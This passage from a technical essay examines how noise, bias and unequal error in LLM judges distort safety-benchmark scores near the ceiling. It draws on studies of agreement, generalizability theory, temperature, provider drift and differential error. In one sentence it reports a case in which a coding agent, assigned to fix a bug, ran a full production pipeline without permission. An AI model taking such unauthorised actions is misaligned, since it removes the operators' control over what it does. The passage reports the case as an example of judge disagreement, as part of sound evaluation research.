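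The balanced figure also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although false alarms have far more effect on the number of flags near the ceiling. A judge with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a balanced kappa of 0.74, as does a judge with rates of 87% and 13%. On A's 1,000 answers, the first would raise about 14 flags and the second about 134.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar validation, in which three people and an LLM judge rated a balanced sample of 80 items for severity from 1 to 5, covering models' reasoning and their final answers. With the ratings converted to safe or unsafe, the kappa between the judge and the people was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers. That is reasonable support for using the judge to study models that fail often, but much weaker support for using it to measure a one-point gap near the ceiling. Even if 40 of the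 80 items were safe and the judge flagged none of them as unsafe, a false-alarm rate of 7% would still be plausible.

Correlations between graded scores drop when models score near the ceiling, for a related reason. Suppose a judge's severity scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the true severities vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the judge's scores correlate with them at 0.93. If nearly all the answers are harmless and the true severities have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.45. The judge's errors are the same size in both cases, but the true severities vary less in the second.

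The intraclass correlation shows the same thing for the two graders at the start of this section. Their disagreement contributes a variance of 0.015 whether 50% or 2% of answers are flagged, but the variance between answers falls from 0.235 at 50% to 0.0046 at 2%. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a similar drop for whole benchmarks, which can have high reliability overall but almost none among models that pass every item.

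In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored 2,904 records of AI coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10, after researchers had inserted failures of varying severity into the sessions. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, with an average error of about one point. The reference scores came from a more elaborate LLM pipeline that knew which failure was in each session, so the correlation measures agreement with that pipeline. On a test where nearly every answer deserves a 1 or a 2, a one-point error would be as large as the differences between answers, so the average error would be a better guide than the correlation to how well the judge would perform.

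### How well people and judges agree about safety

Recent studies of safety rubrics mostly use sets with many unsafe answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people worked in pairs to judge whether each of 90 model responses broke a particular rule, with each pair reading 30. The two people in each pair agreed on 88.9% of responses overall (kappa 0.76). The LLM judge agreed with individual people on 86.7% (kappa 0.71), about as often as they agreed with each other.

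If both graders in a pair used "violation" equally often, 88.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 also imply that the less common verdict made up about 36% of the total, so scores were far from the ceiling. People would probably disagree less often on a test where most answers are plainly harmless. But even if they disagreed only a tenth as often, they would still dispute 1.1% of answers, slightly more than the whole gap between A and B.

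*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports lower agreement. The test cut off the second half of a user's last message and checked whether the model noticed that information was missing or gave an overconfident answer. Two independent clinicians graded the same 50 answers without knowing which model wrote them. One accepted 52% and the other 70%. They agreed on 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. With only 50 answers, the estimate of agreement is quite uncertain, and the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.24 to 0.68.

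Four LLM judges also graded the study's answers. On the 198 answers that all four could grade, their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.65. On the 50 answers the clinicians graded, each judge's kappa with the stricter clinician was lower, between 0.26 and 0.55. All four judges accepted 31 of the 50, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. Judges can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes.

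At the other extreme, three experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) labelled model responses independently and all gave the same verdict on 97.88% of them, which means an average pair agreed on 98.6%. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of responses the experts called unsafe. At this level of pairwise agreement, kappa would be 0.97 if they called half the responses unsafe, but 0.29 if they called 1% unsafe.

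### How the wording of a rubric causes disagreement

The same graders can agree almost perfectly on one criterion and hardly at all on another. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people rated 50 responses on how a model refuses a request. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), which concerns AI in local government, two people rated responses on quality and safety criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority verdict of three LLM judges with a human consensus on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The table shows the criteria with the highest and lowest agreement. The last row covers the six judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, on English answers to 56 requests involving violence, crime and similar harms.

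| Study | Graders | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PsychoSafe* | Two people | Refusal 0.85, outside references 0.89 (kappa) | Psychological grounding 0.20, relevance 0.29 |
| *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* | Two people | Toxicity, refusal and others, at least 0.97 (alpha) | Agent safety and conciseness, about 0.65 |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* | Majority of three judges against a human consensus | No referral to help 0.97 (kappa) | Embellishing 0.34 |
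| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Six LLM judges | Refusal 0.90 (alpha) | Cultural sensitivity 0.03 |

Graders do well when they can point to something in the text, such as a refusal or a helpline number, but badly when they have to supply the standard themselves. In *PsychoSafe*, the LLM judge scored psychological grounding an average of 0.56 points higher than one human grader did and 0.94 higher than the other. The term "psychological grounding" can be read in two ways, and the researchers suspect that the humans compared each response with psychological theory in general, while the judge looked at whether it was reasonable given what the user had written.

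A clear criterion can also fail to fit the prompt. After cutting the messages in his medical test, Afrasyab found that some asked for rewriting or administrative help, where a warning about missing information would be out of place. The four judges were unanimous on 56% of the answers to these prompts, and on 88% where the cut had left a question that could not be answered safely. He warns against reading this as cause and effect, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

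Even a single judge can apply the same criterion inconsistently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe a response that Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation. The judge cited a lack of warnings only for the Hindi version, although the English version had none either.

### When graders disagree about values

More careful wording would not settle every dispute. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue that some texts are ambiguous, so coders can disagree about them without either being wrong. They therefore question the usual assumption in content analysis that each text has a single correct classification. On their view, forcing coders to agree would discard information about the text.

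Safety graders can disagree about what counts as unsafe and how serious a violation is. On the requests for advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers as unsafe because it treated any such advice from a language model in regulated fields as unsafe. Other judges accepted most of the same answers. Agreement among the six judges on safety was slightly worse than chance in English, with an alpha of −0.04. In one of Apollo Research's sessions, an agent assigned to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2 out of 10, partly because the run had finished without trouble. GPT-5.5 scored it 7 because nobody had authorised the run. People also disagree about whether a reckless act is serious if it ends well.

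The direction of graders' disagreements helps distinguish different standards from carelessness. Afrasyab's two clinicians disagreed on 13 answers, and their acceptance rates imply that the more lenient one accepted 11 of those. Random slips would have split more evenly, so the clinicians more likely applied different standards.

But a ranking has to apply the same rule to every model. Suppose that, besides its 5 clearly unsafe answers, model A gives 20 answers that only a strict grader would flag, while B gives 15 clearly unsafe answers and no borderline ones. A is safer under a lenient rule, with an unsafe rate of 0.5% to B's 1.5%. Under a strict rule, A's rate rises to 2.5% and B is safer. A panel with equal numbers of strict and lenient graders would put both models at 1.5%, a tie that appears under neither rule. Evaluators can respect both views by stating each rule and publishing a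 score for each. If the models rank in the same order under both rules, the dispute doesn't affect the ranking. Otherwise, readers need to know which rule produced the published ranking.

### What clearer criteria, training and discussion achieve

The differences between criteria suggest that evaluators would gain a lot by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. They don't show how much, because a refusal is easier to recognise than relevance however the rubric describes them. To isolate the effect of the wording, the same graders would have to judge the same answers under two versions of a rubric. The rise in correct flags at MagicSchool is also hard to attribute to its rubrics, because the company changed other things too.

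*Beyond Binary Labels* goes furthest in using concrete questions, with a separate rubric for each prompt. The judge answers a list of yes/no questions about the response, records its evidence and any exemption it applied, and then gives a verdict. Human experts review the rubrics and reject those that fail set requirements. Disputes are easier to trace with these rubrics because two graders who reach different verdicts can see which question they answered differently.

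A detailed rubric only helps if the grader follows it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare answers on five criteria, including safety, and then give an overall verdict. The judges' own scores on the criteria left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without extended reasoning. Some of this unexplained variation may be legitimate, because judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. Some judges also often failed to give a safety score.

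Experience may help people agree even without detailed instructions. The three experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* had all worked on AI safety evaluation or similar labelling, and they reached 97.88% agreement without seeing the rubrics written for the judge. Professional training did not ensure agreement in Afrasyab's study, where all the raters were physicians using the same criterion and materials. The two independent clinicians agreed on only 37 of the 50 answers, while Afrasyab, the third rater, agreed with the stricter of the two on 47.

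Discussion or a majority vote can turn such disagreements into one label per answer, but the label depends on who took part. In Afrasyab's study, the majority accepted 54% of the answers, close to the stricter clinician's 52%, because the third rater usually sided with that clinician. If the third rater had thought more like the lenient clinician, the majority could have accepted close to 70% of the same answers. Evaluators who resolve disagreements this way should also publish how well the raters agreed beforehand, as *Beyond Binary Labels* does.

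## Separating the sources of variation in a graded score

Agreement measures such as kappa combine all the disagreement between graders into one number. To make a score more precise, evaluators need to know where the disagreement comes from. Having a judge grade the same answer several times helps if its verdict changes from run to run, but grading more answers with one judge doesn't remove differences in strictness between judges.

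### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has the same problem, because a pupil's essay mark depends on the topic, the marker and the day. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and colleagues published generalizability theory, a method for separating these influences, and Robert Brennan later wrote its standard textbook. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the aim as finding out how far a score would hold under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. For a safety score, these could be other test prompts, another capable judge, another wording of the judge's instructions, or another run, and each kind of condition is called a "facet".

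Researchers start with a generalizability study. They cross the facets, so that every judge grades every answer under every wording several times. They then estimate a variance for each facet and each interaction between facets. The judge variance measures how much judges differ in overall strictness. The item-by-judge interaction measures how much they disagree about which answers are unsafe, even if their overall unsafe rates match.

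The two graders in the kappa example each flagged 20 of 1,000 answers but had only five flags in common. They were equally strict, so their disagreement was either interaction or random variation between runs. Telling these apart would require each grader to grade the same answers more than once.

Researchers then use the variances in a decision study, which predicts how precise other designs would be. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example in which raters score people's performance on tasks. The raters hardly differ in strictness (a variance of 0.003), but people's results depend heavily on which tasks they get (0.493, compared with 0.298 for true differences between people). Ten tasks with one rater therefore give more precise scores than five tasks with three raters, with ten ratings per person instead of fifteen. The generalizability coefficient,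 the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people, rises from 0.73 to 0.82.

### Which errors shrink with more prompts

Suppose evaluators grade one model's answers to N prompts, using M judges, V wordings of the judge's instructions and R runs of each combination. The variance of the model's average score is the sum of these terms:

- σ²(item)/N
- σ²(judge)/M
- σ²(wording)/V
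- σ²(item × judge)/(N × M)
- σ²(item × wording)/(N × V)
- σ²(judge × wording)/(M × V)
- σ²(remainder)/(N × M × V × R)

More prompts shrink every term with N in it. That includes the item-by-judge interaction, because a judge's odd verdicts on particular answers partly cancel over a long test. The judge term shrinks only with more judges.

In the running example, suppose judges' false-alarm rates average about 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and their mistakes on individual answers are independent. With one wording and one run, the 95% margins on A's flagged rate, in percentage points, are as follows.

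| Test prompts | 1 judge | 3 judges | 10 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Three judges on 1,000 prompts do as well as one judge on 10,000, with less than a third as many verdicts. With one judge, going from 10,000 to 100,000 prompts gains almost nothing.

If the same judges grade two models, the judges' general strictness cancels out of the difference between the models' scores, just as a shared false-alarm rate does. Generalizability theory therefore separates absolute error, which a developer has to count when certifying that a model is below a limit, from relative error, which is all that matters for ranking one model against another.

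*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) works out the relative error for benchmarks that LLM judges score. If every judge grades both models' answers to the same prompts, with one wording, the variance of the gap is

2 × [σ²(model × item)/N + σ²(model × judge)/M + σ²(model × item × judge)/(N × M) + σ²(remainder)/(N × M × R)].

The model-by-judge term measures how much judges differ in which models they favour, and it does not depend on the number of prompts, N. Suppose these differences make the gap between A and B vary across judges with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With a single judge, the margin of error on the gap is then about 1 point, as large as the gap itself, even with a million prompts. Averaging four judges would halve that margin if their preferences were unrelated, but it would not remove a bias that all four shared towards the same model.

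Evaluators can publish either this margin or a generalizability coefficient. The coefficient is harder to estimate because it also depends on how much the models truly differ, and most studies test only a few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software around a model) and estimated a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, so the models' relative positions depended heavily on the benchmark. With 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, the projected coefficient would rise only to 0.51.

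### Messing's study of a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Four models (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) each answered 36 prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a prompt and one model's answer.

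Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each graded every item eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12. The judges marked 94% of answers safe.

| Source | Share of the variance in single verdicts | What reduces its effect on the average |
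|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44% | More items or more judges |
| Remainder, mostly run-to-run variation | 28% | More items, judges, wordings or runs |
| Differences between items | 22% | More items |
| Item-by-wording interaction | 4% | More items or more wordings |
| Everything else | 1% | Depends on the term |

The largest share, 43.9% before rounding, came from judges disagreeing about which answers were unsafe. They disagreed mostly about a few borderline answers, such as refusals that some judges considered inadequate. Temperature hardly mattered. Wording also mattered little, but Messing calls that estimate a lower bound because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases.

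For the full design, the average safe rate was 94.2%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Doubling the items would cut the variance of that average by 38.7%, more than any other single change. The cut would be 50% if all the variance shrank as items were added, so about 23% of it must come from other sources. Even with unlimited items, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points, still larger than the gap between A and B. Using a single judge would roughly double the variance, while five more repeat runs would reduce it by less than 0.1%.

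Messing also compared the costs of 360 designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight runs raised the cost to 120 times the original and cut the standard error by only another 3%. At the original cost, grading fewer items with more judges cut the standard error by 9%.

The usual 95% interval accounts only for the choice of prompts. Messing calculated it for each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature, and checked whether it contained the average over all of them. It did 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other sources of error. The check was lenient because every combination used the same 141 answers, so the choice of prompts couldn't move a score away from the average. With new prompts for each combination, the usual interval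 would probably have missed the average more often.

Adding items can make the usual confidence interval less likely to contain the true score. In one of Messing's simulations, coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around a score that the choice of judge, wording and temperature had shifted. He set those three effects to similar sizes to make the pattern visible, so the percentages don't describe a real benchmark.

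### How far these results carry over

The item-by-judge interaction's 44% share depends on the scale. Messing's main analysis uses probabilities, where a rise from 1% to 2% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 51%. On the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, the first rise is much larger, and the interaction's share becomes 87%. The interaction's standard deviation under the logit model is more than 12 units. A shift of that size would raise a 50% probability to above 99.999%, so most verdicts are nearly certain under the model. The interaction is the largest source of variation on both scales, but neither percentage applies directly to a test where 99.5% of answers are safe.

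The share also depends on the judges. In a separate check, it was 60.6% with three frontier models as judges and 23.8% with Messing's original three. The unsafe verdicts in the main study add up to the equivalent of only about eight answers out of 141, so a few answers strongly influence every estimate.

For anyone comparing models, the biggest limitation is that the analysis does not separate the interaction between judge and tested model. If one judge is harsh on Grok's style of answering, the analysis counts that harshness as item-by-judge interaction, as if the affected answers were unrelated. The formula then divides it by the number of items, but adding items would not shrink it in a comparison of Grok with another model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes a similar objection, saying that Messing's approach assesses the quality of the labels and not the benchmark's ability to compare systems.

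Judges can also become a relatively larger source of variation as scores rise. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated how much variance in judged scores came from the test scenarios and how much from the judges. For a Qwen model with an average score of 7.1, the variances were 1.53 for scenarios and 0.95 for judges. For a Gemini model averaging 8.75, they were 0.41 and 0.44. Both variances were lower for the higher-scoring model, but the scenario variance was lower by a larger proportion.

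Messing suggests starting with a pilot of at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs, which costs less than a dollar and shows which source of variation is largest. Near the ceiling, a pilot that small may show nothing. If the judge in the running example scored 30 of A's answers once, there would be about a two-in-three chance that it flagged none of them. Messing's simulations of the method also left out success rates above 90%.

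Unstable verdicts can still show where human labels are most useful. In another of Messing's tests, three judges decided whether 50 answers about state institutions favoured one country over another. The judges matched the human majority every time on the one-third of answers where verdicts varied least between set-ups, but only 54.6% of the time on the one-third where they varied most.

### What temperature 0 fixes

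A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and, at a temperature of 1, picks according to those probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable word, so many evaluators assume that a judge at this setting always gives the same verdict.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested whether an LLM judge gives the same verdicts when rerun on the same items. The judge was part of a safety-testing tool that J-AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, released as open-source software in September 2025. The tool didn't set a temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline items split almost evenly between pass and fail. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, verdicts on one or two of seven borderline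 items still changed even when Tamba forced the judge to take the most probable word. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support setting the temperature.

Tamba's seven items were borderline, so they don't show how often verdicts change across a whole test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated requests at temperature 0 or altered a random seed.

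This noise has a modest effect on an average score. Suppose ten of A's 1,000 answers are borderline and the judge flags each of them half the time. The number of flags then varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6, or 0.16 points on the score. That could reverse the order of two models 0.1 points apart, but it is too small to explain a one-point gap. A rule that blocks a release after a single failed item is much more sensitive to this noise.

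Running the judge at temperature 0 also hides its uncertainty. A judge that flags the painkiller answer in three readings out of ten at temperature 1 will probably pass it every time at temperature 0. Its verdicts become more repeatable but no more likely to be right.

Repeat runs at a higher temperature show which false alarms are random. If the judge's 1% false-alarm rate were entirely due to chance, a majority vote over three runs would lower it to about 0.03%. Voting would not remove systematic errors, however. In Messing's data, the item-by-judge interaction was larger than the run-to-run variation, which suggests that a second judge would usually help more than a second run.

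The tested model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, and repeating the judge's verdict does not capture this variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four models repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of flips between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Evaluators need several answers to each prompt to measure this variation. With only one answer per prompt, as in Messing's study, it is counted as part of the differences between items.

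### Judges that change within hours

Evaluators often reach their judge through a provider's online service. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether such a judge gives the same result when sent the same request again. Their judge ranked ten candidates from arithmetic tasks. When they resent 100 requests unchanged a day later, only 78 returned the same ranking, although the recorded details about the model hadn't changed.

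The researchers first called this overnight drift, then ran an experiment that ruled it out. They sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days, at least two hours apart. Median agreement was 80.5% between rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days. Results changed within hours, but waiting longer made no difference. Five further days gave medians of 81.5% and 81.0% respectively, although agreement within a single day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%.

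Similar services from four providers had median agreement between 74% and 88%. A likely cause of the disagreement is that providers process many users' requests together, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. When Zhu and Zhang ran a judge on their own hardware with software designed to prevent this, 1.3% of rankings differed between rounds while the server was quiet and 10.8% while it was busy.

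Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services, reports that its judges' results varied by 10–15% from one day to the next. It also reports that using a panel of three judges with reworded instructions cut the variance by at least half. Zhu and Zhang's results suggest that repeats on the same day might have varied just as much.

An exact match on a ranking of ten is a strict test, since one swap between neighbours counts as a failure. Pairs of candidates kept the same order 98.6% of the time, and this pairwise rate is probably a better guide to yes/no safety verdicts.

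An earlier part of the audit more closely resembles the problem of ranking models near the ceiling. A judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. When it repeated the task, its estimates changed by a median of only 0.007, but the median correlation between the resulting rankings was just 0.40. In a typical group, the two closest estimates differed by less than a billionth, so tiny changes reordered them. Averaging didn't make the rankings stable enough to pass the researchers' test, even in a simulation with 748,000 calls to the judge.

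Grader noise distorts results much less when the true differences are large. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), raising a judge's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical spread of its repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01. The correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88, because the researchers had chosen answers from three widely separated levels.

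Lasting drift is still possible, because a provider can replace the model it serves under a given name. If evaluators grade A in March and B in September, a change in the judge could create a gap unrelated to either model. They can avoid this by grading both models' answers in one session, in mixed order. Zhu and Zhang also recommend recording the model version that the service returns with each response, though they found that even a fixed version doesn't guarantee identical results.

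### Choosing the best of several set-ups

If scores vary with the judge, the wording and the run, a developer can raise a score by trying several set-ups and publishing the best one. Suppose the set-ups are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score then exceeds the mean by 0.56σ for two set-ups, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten.

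Suppose B's score varies across set-ups with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If B's developer tries ten set-ups and publishes the best score, B gains about 0.46 points on average, and the expected published gap between A and B falls from 0.79 points to 0.33. If both developers do this, the gains cancel on average, but readers can't tell from the published scores who has done it.

Messing simulated this with the variances from his safety data and found that it inflated the safe rate by 6 points. That would lift an average safe rate of 94% to 100%, the top of the scale, so the simulation probably overstates the possible inflation. In a similar simulation with political ratings from 1 to 5, publishing the best of ten added 0.26 points. Averaging over eight wordings with one judge reduced that advantage by only 12%, compared with 30% for three judges with one wording and 46% for five wordings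 and three judges together.

Developers have also selected among versions of a model. Messing cites a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. For 27 equally good variants, the factor is about 2.0, or 30% more than for ten (Messing says roughly 40%). Some variants may really have been better than others, so noise may not explain all of the best score's lead.

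Choosing the measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated requests gave the same full ranking 78% of the time, the same top candidate 95% of the time, and the same order for 98.6% of pairs. The researchers had chosen the full ranking and a 99% threshold in advance, so they reported that the judge had failed.

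## When the grader errs more on one model than on another

So far, the judge in the running example has had the same error rates on A's answers as on B's. Suppose instead that A often mentions quantities in harmless answers, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of A's safe answers but still 1% of B's. On average, it flags about 24 of A's 1,000 answers and about 22 of B's. B gets the better published score even though it gives three times as many unsafe answers as A.

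Statisticians call it differential error when a grader's error rates differ between the models being compared. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to a 1954 paper by Irwin Bross. Unequal error rates can enlarge, hide or reverse a true difference between models, whereas equal rates can only shrink it.

### How unequal error rates distort a gap

Let f_A and d_A be the judge's false-alarm rate and detection rate on A's answers, and f_B and d_B its rates on B's. Each model now has its own flagged-rate formula. Subtracting one from the other gives

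p_B − p_A = (d_A − f_A)(u_B − u_A) + (f_B − f_A)(1 − u_B) + (d_B − d_A)u_B.

The first term is the true gap, shrunk by the slope d_A − f_A, and it is the only term left when the grader's error rates are the same for both models. The other two terms are the differential error. Near the ceiling, a difference in false-alarm rates affects the published gap far more than an equal difference in detection rates. B's unsafe rate is 1.5%, so a one-point difference in false-alarm rates moves the gap by 0.985 points, while a one-point difference in detection rates moves it by 0.015.

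With a false-alarm rate of 2% on A's answers, the first term is 0.78 points and the second is −0.985, so B appears 0.2 points ahead. On 1,000 prompts, chance could easily hide a gap that small. On 100,000 prompts, the judge would flag about 2,390 of A's answers and 2,185 of B's. That difference is three times its standard error, so the wrong ranking would look statistically significant.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, expresses the same result in terms of error counts. The judge's flag count for each model is the true count plus false alarms minus misses. A has 20 false alarms and 1 miss, so the judge flags 19 answers too many. B has 10 false alarms and 3 misses, so the judge flags 7 too many. The judge's errors therefore add 12 more flags to A than to B, which more than cancels A's true lead of 10 answers.

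Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates increases B's false lead from 0.2 points to 0.26, because the correction divides the differential error by d − f. The increase is small because this judge is good, with a d − f of 0.79. For a judge with a d − f of 0.2, the correction would multiply the error by five.

### The tipping point

A reader who sees only the published scores can still ask how large a difference in false-alarm rates would explain the whole gap. Suppose both models have the same unsafe rate u, and the judge detects their unsafe answers equally well. The gap then consists entirely of false alarms, and

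f_B − f_A = (p_B − p_A)/(1 − u).

Near the ceiling, 1 − u is almost 1, so the tipping point is about as large as the published gap. In the original example, the judge flagged 14 of A's answers and 22 of B's. Those counts could come from two equally safe models if the judge wrongly flags 1.0% of A's safe answers and 1.8% of B's.

Unequal detection rates are a much less likely explanation. If both models had an unsafe rate of 1.5% and the false-alarm rates were equal, the judge would have to catch 80% of B's unsafe answers and only 27% of A's to produce the same flags.

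A difference of 0.8 points in false-alarm rates is hard to rule out. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, evaluators would need about 3,500 labelled safe answers from each model, more than three times as many as the test contains. A validation study with a few hundred labels can find no significant difference between the models and still be far from ruling out one as large as the tipping point.

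A judge can agree closely with the reference labels overall and still rank two models in the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of every model's answers, its bias on any one model can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). The judge in the example is right on about 98.8% of answers, which guarantees the order of models more than 2.4 points apart. Guaranteeing the order of models one point apart would take agreement above 99.5% on both.

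That is a worst case, and a real judge's errors may be much more even. How uneven they are is an empirical question.

### Apologies and other matters of style

A judge that isn't told which model wrote an answer can still treat two models differently, because models write differently. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If one agent takes more steps than another, such a judge will underrate it.

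Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran the most direct test on safety in *Safer or Luckier?*. They asked 11 LLM judges to pick the safer answer in each of 2,303 pairs, which responded to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse material. They then changed the answers in ways unrelated to safety. In one version, they added an apology at the start saying that the chatbot couldn't respond, and left the rest of the answer unchanged, whether or not it was harmful.

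When a judge compared an answer with an apologetic copy of that answer, the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo instead preferred the copy almost every time, by a net 97%, and GPT-4o preferred it by a net 83%. Command R preferred the original by a net 49%, while Command R Plus, made by the researchers' employer, Cohere, was almost unaffected.

The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, as they would in a real comparison. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges. Adding a fake citation lowered it by up to 8 points, and longer wording had little effect. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to these changes.

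These numbers are limited evidence about current safety scores. The judges date from 2024, and they chose between two answers instead of passing or failing each one, so a 10-point shift in win rate is not a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates. But near the ceiling, an effect a tenth as large would be enough to explain a gap like the one between A and B.

Some suspected cues have little effect. In a randomised experiment, Li had judges assess proposed software fixes with or without the AI agent's closing message about its work. Li expected the message to make judges accept more of the failed fixes. The acceptance rate changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The experiment could not rule out increases of one to three and a half points, which would be negligible in most coding comparisons but not between two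 models near the ceiling.

The wording of the prompt can have the same effect as the style of the answer. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic grader flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. Over all six types of prompt, the grader had an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and 1 is perfect.) But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one type of prompt to 33.3% for another. With only 48 answers per type, those differences were not statistically significant. On a larger matched sample, though, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the grader, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another language model, so the comparison is better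 evidence that the two graders' estimates differ than it is of which one is right.

### Judges from different developers

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models for "omission harm", the harm a model does by leaving out medical information that a patient urgently needs. Judge models scored this harm from 0 to 4. With identical rubrics, Google's judges gave the lowest scores, Anthropic's the highest, and OpenAI's fell in between. In a check on 351 answers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores averaging half a point higher than Gemini 3 Flash's. The two gave the same score to half the answers and were within one point on 99%.

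A constant offset like this doesn't change the difference between two models' average scores, but it can change the difference between their shares of answers above a threshold, because it moves more answers across the threshold for a model with many borderline ones.

Gringras tested whether models withhold more from patients than from doctors who ask about the same case, and the size of the difference also varied by judge. It was 0.22 points with Gemini 3 Flash, 0.16 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.07 with GPT-5.2. The last two judges graded smaller samples, and their intervals included zero, so chance may account for some of the spread.

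The choice of grader affected which model appeared to withhold more. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded with a detailed checklist of actions, the difference was 0.65 points for its own answers and 0.38 for Llama 4's. When Gemini 3 Flash graded, the difference was 0.06 for Claude Opus and 0.83 for Llama 4. The reversal can't be attributed to the graders alone, because they used different rubrics and graded partly different sets of answers. But it is evidence against the idea that a grader always favours its own answers.

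### One judge, two models

Fiedler showed a shared correction failing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The benchmark doesn't test safety, but its answer key makes the judge's errors easy to measure. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option.

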